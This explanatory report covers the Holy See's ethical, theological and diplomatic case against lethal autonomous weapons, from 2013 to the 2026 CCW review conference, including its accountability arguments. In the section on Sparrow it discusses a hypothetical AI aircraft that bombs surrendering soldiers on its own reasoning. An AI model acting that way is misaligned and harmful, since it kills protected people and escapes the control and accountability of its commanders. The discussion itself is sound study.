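# The Holy See's ethical and theological case against autonomous weapons

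## Who speaks for the Holy See, and what it asks states to do

The Holy See is the government of the Catholic Church. It speaks for the pope, signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors with more than 180 states. Since 2013 its diplomats have argued at the United Nations that no machine should decide to kill a human being. They object to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Holy See's case starts from a religious belief about the worth of every person, but it makes that case to all governments, religious or secular. It asks them for a halt to development, a binding treaty and, most recently, a ban on weapons that target people.

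The Holy See is legally distinct from Vatican City, the small state that houses it, and older. It is a permanent observer at the UN General Assembly, so its representative may speak but not vote. Its position is stronger in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Holy See joined that treaty in 1997 as a full party, with the same status as the United States or Russia.

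The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains that it is a framework convention to which the parties have so far attached five protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. Campaigners' favorite precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because states banned the weapon before anyone had used it.

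All 128 parties to the CCW must agree before it can decide anything. Any party, including the Holy See, can therefore veto a decision, and in practice this lets any military power that doesn't want a treaty block one there.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

For years the parties could not agree on how to describe LAWS. On 4 September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts, the body that prepares the CCW's work on LAWS, adopted a description by consensus. The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes and analyzes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), on the Japanese news site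 日本時事新聞, the experts excluded weapons where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

In August 2021 the Holy See's Geneva mission gave an example of a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). Catholic Review (2021) reported that the mission warned of "swarms of 'kamikaze' mini drones" and what they might do in a city without direct human supervision. If a commander released such a swarm over a district and its software worked out which people were fighters and sent the drones at them, the swarm would be a LAWS because no person would have chosen whom to attack or when. A remotely piloted drone is not a LAWS if the pilot chooses the target and pulls the trigger.

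These two can be hard to tell apart. Sari points out that in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. It can therefore be impossible to tell in advance which parts of the network make up the weapon under the experts' wording. No treaty contains their description yet, and states may reopen it when they draft one.

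### Which documents bind Catholics, and to what

Church statements on autonomous weapons differ a good deal in authority. The most authoritative is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical that Pope Leo XIV released on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are papal letters that rank among the most authoritative forms of ordinary Catholic teaching. Leo wrote that the decision to use lethal force "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control", a sentence that Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) singled out.

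An encyclical is not normally an infallible definition, and this one does not define a dogma. *Lumen Gentium* (1964), a document of the Second Vatican Council, says Catholics owe such teaching a "religious submission of mind and will". Roughly, they should presume that the pope is right and make a serious effort to agree. It adds that the weight of a teaching depends on the kind of document, how often popes repeat the point and how they phrase it.

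Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on artificial intelligence dated January 2025. Pope Francis approved it, which makes it part of ordinary papal teaching, at a lower grade than an encyclical. In his address to the G7 summit in June 2024, Francis asked governments to ban the use of autonomous weapons. The address was a speech to politicians and on its own calls for little more than a respectful hearing, but it gained weight when the doctrinal note took up its request.

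The Holy See's statements and working papers from Geneva are diplomatic documents. Many come from three archbishops who served there as permanent observer: Silvano Tomasi, Ivan Jurkovič and Ettore Balestrero. Their texts are the best evidence of what the Holy See wants from states, but they bind Catholics in conscience only where they repeat what a pope has taught.

The Holy See's position combines a moral principle, that people must keep control of lethal force, with practical judgements about how to secure it, such as that a moratorium is the right means or that the CCW is the right forum. The Vatican's doctrinal office conceded in 1990 that church interventions of this practical kind can have deficiencies. A Catholic officer who believes that a moratorium would only help the other side may oppose it in good faith, but the view that software may be left to decide whom to kill is much harder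 to reconcile with the encyclical.

Oddly, the Holy See's diplomats stated the position in 2013, more than a decade before it appeared in a doctrinal note or an encyclical, which carry more authority. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales has also taken up the position. In *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, it supports a moratorium until states have negotiated a binding treaty.

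### How the demand changed, 2013 to 2026

On 14 November 2013 Tomasi made the Holy See's first request, telling the CCW parties that he supported "a mandate to start thinking about these important and urgent matters" (Tomasi 2013, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*). He did not ask for a ban. He called autonomous weapons and drones distinct, then spent most of his speech on drones, which were already killing people.

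In 2015 he made his objection more precise. He objected to combining the capacity to kill with the loss of effective human control, not to autonomy as such. On this view, neither a robot that clears mines by itself nor a lethal weapon that a person really does control is objectionable. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction, which is missing from headlines about the Vatican wanting to ban "AI weapons."

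By April 2016 the Holy See had submitted a working paper on "elements supporting the prohibition" of LAWS. In November 2018 Jurkovič directly urged the parties to take the "courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as quoted in Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018).

Because companies and armies go on building autonomous weapons during the years it takes to negotiate a ban, the Holy See called for a moratorium. At the CCW's previous review conference, in December 2021, its delegation asked for treaty negotiations, a moratorium during the talks and a new international organisation for artificial intelligence, as Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) reported. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, made the same requests to the General Assembly in September 2023. According to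 The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023), he wanted a pause long enough for states to negotiate an agreement and liked the idea of an AI organisation that would promote peaceful exchange of the technology.

From 2024 the Holy See's requests became firmer and included a deadline. In August of that year Balestrero, speaking for the Holy See in Geneva, called for a legally binding instrument and an immediate moratorium. That autumn the Holy See backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit LAWS "that function without human control or oversight". This wording reflects Tomasi's point that the fault lies in the loss of control. In September 2025 the Holy See (2025) specified that the moratorium should cover development and use. A month later the Holy See (2025) repeated its support for a treaty within a year.

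The Holy See set out its position most fully in a November 2026 paper (CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10). It submitted the paper to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference three weeks after Pope Leo had publicly urged the conference to act. As quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium and also called for "a clear and specific prohibition" on weapons "that target human beings" and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

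InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) describes two stages, a moratorium now and then a treaty that prohibits those two groups and regulates everything else. Payne's *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (2026) likewise reports a proposal for a binding agreement, with a moratorium in the meantime. InfoVaticana describes the second group more loosely than the Holy See does, as systems that "can" cause casualties by accident, which would include nearly every weapon. The official wording, "can be expected to", is a stricter test.

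Read literally, the Holy See's formula is still stricter than international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. That law permits an attack that will foreseeably kill some civilians, provided the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's formula has no such allowance and would rule out any autonomous weapon that a commander can expect to kill someone by accident.

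Jurkovič wanted LAWS prohibited as a class. The later formula is narrower if InfoVaticana has the scheme right, because some systems could stay lawful under regulation, such as one that attacks unoccupied military equipment where nobody is likely to be hurt. This brings the Holy See close to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. A two-part proposal is also easier to negotiate than a total ban, though it is hard to know whether that was the motive.

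### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they did have several proposals for the expert group's next steps, which 日本時事新聞 compared with the decision the conference finally adopted.

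| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
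| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

The Holy See's paper is dated Thursday 19 November. By that evening, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, every operative part of the leading treaty proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. The majority then made concessions through Friday night, including changing "protocol" to "instrument". At about two in the morning, the text on screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The session ended just before five on Saturday 21 November.

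Under the final document the parties adopted, as described by 日本時事新聞, the expert group is to draw up, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should carry it out. The group will meet twice in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. In its 2028 report, it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take and whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the experts' points from September, including that weapons must operate under responsible human command and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

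The parties accepted some of the Holy See's language but none of its main requests. They did not agree to a moratorium, treaty negotiations or a prohibition on weapons that target people.

Accounts of the result differ. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relies on the Guardian, says the talks "collapsed". The ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity. The Swiss are right that there was progress, though it was small. Under the old mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the experts had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument", and under the new one they have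 to produce the instrument. But the expert group also works by consensus, so any state that opposes a binding protocol can stop the group from recommending one in 2028.

The final document does not name the states that blocked the treaty. Løvold and the Guardian both give Russia a central role on the last night, though Løvold plainly wants a treaty and was describing a closed meeting partly from what delegates told him. The American position is easier to document, since the United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding text would be best and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel.

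A recorded vote supports naming Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of negotiations. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The evidence suggests that Russia refused the word "negotiate" at the end, and that the United States had opposed a binding mandate from the start. Israel's role in the CCW talks is less clear. Other states may have been content to let Russia object, since one refusal is enough to block a decision under a consensus rule.

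## Human dignity and moral judgement that cannot be delegated

In May 2014, at the first CCW meeting devoted to autonomous weapons, Archbishop Tomasi asked whether machines programmed to obey international humanitarian law could "truly replace humans in decisions over life and death", and answered that they could not, according to the text reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014). The Holy See has defended that answer ever since with two arguments that its diplomats often combine. The first is that a machine cannot recognise its victim as a person. The second is that whoever delegates the decision hands a moral judgement to something that cannot make one.

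### The victim and the decider

The argument from the victim goes like this:

1. Every person has a worth that nobody can forfeit, and anyone who uses force against people must treat them as people.
2. That is possible only if whoever or whatever picks them out as targets can recognise that they are people.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot recognise a person. It matches sensor readings to a pattern.
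4. So anyone who sends such a weapon to find and kill people treats them as data, and wrongs them even if a soldier could lawfully have shot them.

The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, which collects the Holy See's UN statements, puts the third premise most bluntly in a passage saying that a person is "only a set of numbers" to a machine and interchangeable with others. The Holy See made a similar point in its November 2026 position paper, complaining that artificial intelligence had made war more impersonal, partly by "reducing victims to data", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026).

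The argument from the decider has different premises:

1. Nobody may kill a person without a moral judgement about the case at hand.
2. Moral judgement takes conscience and personal responsibility.
3. Machines have neither. They only calculate.
4. Nobody may hand a decision to something that is incapable of making it.
5. So nobody may hand a machine the decision to kill.

The most authoritative statement of this argument is in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Leo XIV writes that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", and therefore "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems (both quoted in PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*). Archbishop Balestrero had already told the CCW experts that autonomous weapons are not "morally responsible entities" (WFIN, *Holy See urges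 ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons*). He also distinguishes a choice from a decision, as The Catholic Herald (2025) reported. A program can choose between options, but only a human being can decide, because deciding involves weighing ethical considerations such as dignity.

Leo said that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". The argument from the victim also depends on that recognition, which is probably why it is so easy to confuse with the argument from the decider. The two arguments apply to different cases, though. The argument from the victim does not count against a weapon that only ever destroys empty vehicles, but it would count against a human officer who ordered a strike on people he knew only as phone records. By the argument from the decider, a commander does wrong when he releases an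 autonomous weapon, even if it then finds nobody to kill.

### Grounds in theology and philosophy

In Catholic teaching, the human worth in the first premise comes from creation in the image of God. The Catechism, the church's official summary of its doctrine, concludes from this that a human being is "not just something, but someone". *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration from the Vatican's doctrinal office, adds that people keep this dignity whatever they have done, so an enemy soldier has as much of it as a child. This argument goes well beyond international humanitarian law, which lets soldiers kill enemy combatants at almost any time unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. On this view, a robot that hit only lawful combatants would still wrong every one of them, even though it would satisfy the law.

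If nobody can lose their dignity, a weapon cannot destroy it. The complaint must be that killing by machine ignores a person's dignity, much as slavery does. A slave keeps full human worth, and the owner does wrong by ignoring it.

The Catechism defines conscience as a judgement of reason by which a person recognises whether a particular act is right or wrong. Tomasi described such judgement more philosophically in a 2015 speech. Anyone who applies a norm to a real situation, he said, has to interpret and weigh things up in ways "not easily translatable into algorithms". Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas called the virtue of doing this well prudence. They meant the ability to apply general knowledge to particular cases, though the word now suggests caution. Aristotle observed that the young can be good at geometry and still lack prudence, because it takes experience.

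Soldiers need this virtue to apply the law of war. No treaty fixes how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge can justify, so soldiers must judge that themselves under the rule against excessive harm, known as proportionality. According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See's position paper also holds that proportionality and the distinction between fighters and civilians require "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues.

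Aquinas also distinguished prudence from skill. A skilled person gets good results, but a prudent one must also want the right things, because bad desires distort a person's view of what matters in a case. On his account, a machine with a perfect targeting record would have skill at most, which makes the argument hard to answer with better software.

Tomasi also cited Emmanuel Levinas, a French Jewish philosopher who spent most of the Second World War as a prisoner of the Germans. Levinas held that encountering another person's face awakens moral responsibility. By "face" he meant the other's vulnerability more than the visible features, so facial recognition by a machine would not amount to such an encounter. Tomasi inferred that a war in which one side fights only with machines would be even more dehumanised. But gunners and bomber crews have killed people they never met for more than a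 century, so an argument that requires this encounter would also count against much of modern warfare.

Compassion is the most concrete of the grounds. Tomasi said in 2014 that killing calls for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". He added that studies of soldiers show that people are innately averse to taking life. The best-known evidence for that is poor. The US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that at most a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in battle, but the historian Roger Spiller later found no sign that Marshall had collected the data. Individual cases are more convincing. Robert Graves wrote in his memoir of the First World War that he once had a German in his sights, saw that the man was taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting him. He avoided doing it himself by handing the rifle to his sergeant, who killed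 the man.

The Holy See also applies this argument to the aftermath of war. In a position paper described by Catholic World Report, it warns that handing lethal decisions to AI separates decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts", and argues that peacekeeping and rebuilding depend partly on how the two sides fought. Unlike the claim about dignity, this is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

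### Secular versions and the Martens clause

Both arguments have close secular equivalents. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. The report came months before the Holy See first raised the subject at the CCW. Heyns granted that robots might save lives overall, but asked whether letting them decide whom to kill might still be inherently wrong.

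In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued against these weapons on the basis of due process. A court may not leave a verdict to a formula, because the accused is entitled to have a person consider the case and ask whether the rule fits it. Asaro thought that killing in war also requires human consideration, so commanders have a duty not to delegate it to machines. Like the Holy See's argument, his depends on who makes the decision, but it appeals to the rule of law rather than to conscience and prudence. The comparison with a court is a bit strained, since soldiers don't give their enemies a hearing either.

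Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic relied on the Martens clause in their 2018 report *Heed the Call*. Under the clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". *Heed the Call* argued that autonomous weapons conflict with the first because they have no compassion or ethical judgement, and with the second because so many people and governments object to them. The Holy See's delegation in Geneva also used the idea in 2024, when it spoke of an ever-growing "conscience publique" that states cannot ignore.

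Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can by itself make a weapon illegal or is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies. The evidence about public conscience is mixed. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries, commissioned by campaigners, found 61% of adults opposed to lethal autonomous weapons. But in survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use them when told that this would protect American troops. Catholics have a particular reason not to rely too heavily on polls, since the church teaches that conscience can be mistaken.

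The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, on ethical as well as legal grounds. In a 2018 paper on ethics, it stressed that how a person is killed matters, including how the decision was made. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly appealed for a treaty. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). Three months later, the Holy See used similar wording when it requested a prohibition on systems that target human beings.

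### Would a robot that obeys the law be enough?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, spent several years designing what he called an ethical governor for armed robots, with funding from the US Army. When the robot's planning software proposes a shot, the governor checks it against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and estimates the harm to civilians and the damage to protected buildings. It permits the shot only if no constraint forbids it and the robot's orders require it.

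Arkin thought such a robot could eventually behave better than soldiers. It could hold its fire when unsure because it would not need to protect itself, and it would not feel anger or fear, which are among the human emotions Tomasi values but can lead to massacres. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

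Tomasi answered in 2014, without naming Arkin, that programming an "ethical governor" to comply with the law, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because the lack of humanity would remain. His argument therefore does not depend on the technology failing, and no test result could refute it. But it could mean accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose that robots would kill ten bystanders in a battle where soldiers would kill thirty. The other twenty have dignity too, and they would presumably prefer the robots. Tomasi did not say how he would answer this objection.

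Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended a view close to his on secular grounds in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argued first that nobody can write moral judgement down as a list of rules, so a robot cannot reproduce it. This is now a weaker objection to what machines can do, because today's AI systems learn from examples and don't need such a list. Their other argument, which remains stronger, is that even a robot whose decisions matched a good soldier's could not make them for the right reasons, since it has no reasons of its own. They compared it to a soldier who follows every rule but fights because he enjoys killing, and most people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to war.

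That unease seems reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the Holy See's. Purves and his colleagues claim only that a robot's decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect. If the sadist were the only soldier who could rescue a village without killing any villagers, many people would send him. To get from a moral deficiency to an absolute prohibition, the Holy See needs its fourth premise, that nobody may hand a decision to something incapable of making it.

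Some of Arkin's benefits are possible without giving up that premise, if a human decides whether to fire and the software can only stop the shot. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed software of this kind, which would block attacks on protected sites like hospitals. This would also fit paragraph 198, in which Leo XIV rejected the idea of "artificial moral agents" but saw value in instilling sound judgement in AI. Good behaviour can make a system a safer tool, but it does not make it a person who may decide. Leo has since made the same point, saying that "machines are tools, not persons" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*).

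### Why is a shell any better?

One objection is that an artillery shell cannot recognise a person either. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher pressed this point in 2016, arguing that it makes little difference to victims whether a human or a machine controls the weapon, since people under bombardment suffer the same fear and injuries. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, also doubts that dignity is the best reason to oppose them.

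The natural reply is that a shell does not choose its victims. A gunner does, or the officer who set the coordinates, and that person can recognise the victims as people even without seeing them. This is a good reply, but it moves the fault from what the victim undergoes to who made the decision, so the argument about the victim then depends on the argument about the decision-maker. Anyone who wants to keep the two independent has to accept that much long-range bombardment also violates dignity. The Holy See might be willing to accept this, since Tomasi said in 2015 that all wars are "a step backwards from human dignity".

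One difficulty for the argument from the decider is that a commander who releases an autonomous weapon has made a decision, which is to kill whoever fits a certain description in a certain place over the next few hours. He may have thought hard about it. The Holy See can answer that prudence deals with particular cases and that he has judged only a general one. But an officer who shells a hillside hasn't judged each man on it either, and few people think he has delegated anything. The two cases differ in how much can change between the human judgement and the killing. If that is the relevant difference, the objection is a matter of degree, and it grows stronger with the time and area over which a weapon operates without anyone looking again.

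### A landmine, an anti-missile gun and a drone

Crux's *Vatican official prohibit killer robots now before they become reality* (2018) describes the landmine as the first autonomous weapon. A mine contains no AI, but the argument from the victim applies to it in full because it responds to pressure and cannot tell a soldier from a child. The argument from the decider also applies, because whoever laid the mine, perhaps twenty years ago, made a judgement only about the path, and nobody has made one about the person now walking along it.

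The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, to which the Holy See is a party, fits this reasoning well. It bans mines that a person's presence or contact sets off, but allows a soldier to fire a similar charge by hand when he can see who is there. But its supporters worried mainly about the civilians whom mines maim long after a war ends, so the treaty is only weak evidence that states accept the moral argument.

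An anti-missile gun on a warship, such as the American Phalanx, can find incoming missiles and fire at them without a sailor's approval for each shot. It targets objects, so the argument from the victim does not apply. Leo almost certainly did not mean his ban on entrusting machines with "otherwise irreversible decisions" to cover the gun, even though destroying a missile is irreversible. Tomasi's 2015 test, whether a lethal weapon can escape effective human control, fits this case better. A crew that switches the gun on for a known threat and can switch it off again keeps control, though that might not be true if airliners were flying nearby.

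Both arguments apply most clearly to a drone that targets people by profile. In *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare Age AI*, the US bishops' conference (USCCB) describes weapons with algorithms that "search according to target profiles". A profile of an adult with a rifle in a district where there is fighting would fit an enemy fighter, but also a shepherd guarding his flock or a deserter looking for someone to surrender to. Better sensors might rule out the shepherd, but the Holy See's objection would remain because it also covers the enemy fighter.

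The Holy See doubts that having a person approve each strike is always enough. In its position paper, it warns that heavy reliance on automated assessments can weaken a person's own judgement even under formal oversight, according to PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026). In March 2003, for example, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers in charge had little time to decide and accepted the classification. In October 2026 Leo asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", as Silverman reports, a looser phrase than the "control" he had demanded in May. A soldier with a few seconds to accept or reject a drone's match is overseeing the drone, but may have no more chance to judge than the Patriot crew had.

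## Who answers when a machine kills wrongly

After the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, investigators could at least question the soldiers who had accepted the computer's classification. An autonomous weapon may leave them with nobody to question. In his May 2014 speech, which Vatican Radio published, Tomasi warned that such weapons create an "accountability vacuum". A year later he listed the excuses that would produce it. Together the two speeches contain an argument in five steps:

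1. Justice requires that someone answer for a wrongful killing.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. The people behind the machine can each plead that it malfunctioned, or that they could not have known what it would do.
4. So wrongful killings by autonomous weapons will go unpunished.
5. Governments that expect impunity will use these weapons more.

The Holy See holds that a machine has no conscience and so cannot answer for a wrongful killing. Most of the dispute is therefore about the excuses available to the people who deploy it. In the 2015 speech, also published by Vatican Radio, Tomasi said that a person who operates a weapon naturally bears responsibility for collateral damage, but that whoever sends out an autonomous weapon can always blame a bug, a technical failure, a misconception or scrambled communications.

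Tomasi's two speeches don't quite agree. In 2014 he said it would be "impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable". In 2015 he granted that overall responsibility would "clearly" fall on the authority that put the machine to work, but complained that this authority could escape it. The later version is easier to defend because it doesn't require believing that a killing can be nobody's responsibility. It also makes the problem look easier to fix, since good records and stricter laws can make responsibility harder to escape.

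Tomasi ended his argument by cautiously predicting that impunity "could promote" the use of armed robots. He gave no evidence. The prediction is plausible, but commanders also dislike weapons they can't rely on, which tends to discourage their use.

### Intention and double effect

Tomasi also argued that the usual moral test for collateral damage does not work on a machine, because a machine intends nothing. The test is the principle of double effect, which Catholic moralists usually trace to Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its standard form it permits an act with both good and bad effects on four conditions:

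- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person acting intends only the good effect, even if he foresees the bad one.
- The bad effect is not his means to the good one.
- The good is important enough to justify the harm.

A pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also kill a family next door, may meet all four conditions of double effect. He does not meet them if he bombs the family to frighten the factory's workers, even if the same people die and the factory closes either way, because he then intends to kill the family. Tomasi said that nothing in the robotics or computing of 2015 corresponded easily to intention in this sense.

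Tomasi's point is more convincing about weighing harm than about intention. A bomb, like an autonomous weapon, has no intention, and moralists judge the pilot who drops it. They could judge the commander of an autonomous weapon in the same way, since he intends to destroy enemy vehicles and accepts some risk to civilians. But he cannot weigh the harm of each attack against its military value, because he does not know which attacks the machine will make. This matters much more over a town than over empty desert.

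Today's AI systems pursue goals and choose how to achieve them. Engineers might find a rough counterpart in these systems to the distinction between means and side effects, for instance by testing whether a system would still strike if no civilians were present. This could help explain an attack, but it would not give the victims' family anyone to blame.

### Can anyone guarantee what a program will do?

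Tomasi thought that nobody should use an armed robot without assurance that it will never do what its user has forbidden. He said that no program can guarantee this absolutely, because of "logical limitations" that computing theory has revealed.

He was probably thinking of the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The result extends to weapons. If someone had a checker that could always tell whether a drone's software would ever fire at a hospital, he could use it to find out whether any ordinary program stops. He would write drone software that runs the program and then fires at a hospital if the program stops, and he would check that software. Since Turing proved that no procedure can always find this out, the checker cannot exist. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice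 generalised the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

This supports less than Tomasi wanted, because it rules out only a single checker that works for all programs. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program. French engineers did so for the safety software of the driverless Paris Métro line that opened in 1998, and in 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Engineers could probably also prove that a drone's software never gives the order to fire outside certain coordinates, if its position readings are right.

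Nobody can yet prove that a drone will never attack a civilian. A proof would need an exact definition of a civilian in terms of the pixels and radar returns that the software receives. Software that has learned from examples doesn't contain a line of code that defines a rifle or a tractor. Tests can show how often it makes mistakes in conditions like those of the test, but they cannot rule out mistakes. So Tomasi was right about weapons that target people, for practical reasons more than logical ones. His standard is very strict, though, and no commander has absolute assurance about his soldiers or shells either.

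### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The best-known secular version of the argument is in *Killer Robots*, by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned. It has detected that the soldiers want to surrender and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when an AI does it.

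Sparrow thought it unfair to charge the programmers if they had warned the army about the system's limits. A machine that learns from experience will also do things they neither predicted nor controlled, and nobody blames parents for what their grown children do. The commander is a more natural choice, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, a court would be punishing the commander for someone else's choice. The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that people would regret if the offender turned out to be innocent, and he doubted that any machine would ever meet that condition.

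Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too young to answer for what they do. He concluded that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. His argument assumes, much as the Holy See does, that an army owes it even to its enemies that someone accept responsibility for their deaths. Without that, he wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin". When he later relied more directly on respect for enemy soldiers, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons do not really differ in this respect from weapons that armies already accept.

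Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, objects that Sparrow's idea of the machine is incoherent, because the machine's decisions are real enough to excuse the humans but it bears no responsibility for them. The comparison with child soldiers is a fair answer, since children can make real decisions without bearing responsibility for them. But a child is a person who is still growing up, and the Holy See does not think a program is ever a person.

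For this reason the Holy See can't simply borrow Sparrow's argument. Pope Leo XIV (2026) criticised proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality when he addressed a Pontifical Academy for Life meeting on artificial intelligence on 30 October 2026 (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). In the Italian text, he said this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "un'entità senza volto", a faceless entity. If a drone is only a tool, as Leo maintains, its choices cannot relieve its user of responsibility. Leo's position is therefore much closer to Tomasi's 2015 speech, in which someone is responsible but may escape accountability, than to Sparrow's argument.

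Companies already have legal personality, and in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" who could pay for the damage they do. But a company has its own assets and directors who can go to prison. A military drone would have only the money a government gave it, and the government could pay the victims directly.

### What existing law can and cannot reach

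Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with the same Harvard clinic as *Heed the Call*, considers the same people as Sparrow but examines whether a court could hold them liable. A commander who releases a robot intending it to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime, as he would be with any weapon. If he had no such intention, prosecutors might try command responsibility, under which a superior is guilty if he had effective control over his subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them.

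Human Rights Watch thinks command responsibility fails for robots at every point. A robot cannot form a criminal intention, so the commander's subordinate, the robot, has committed no crime. The commander may have had no warning and may have been unable to stop an attack that happened too fast or out of radio contact. Punishing the robot afterwards would make no sense.

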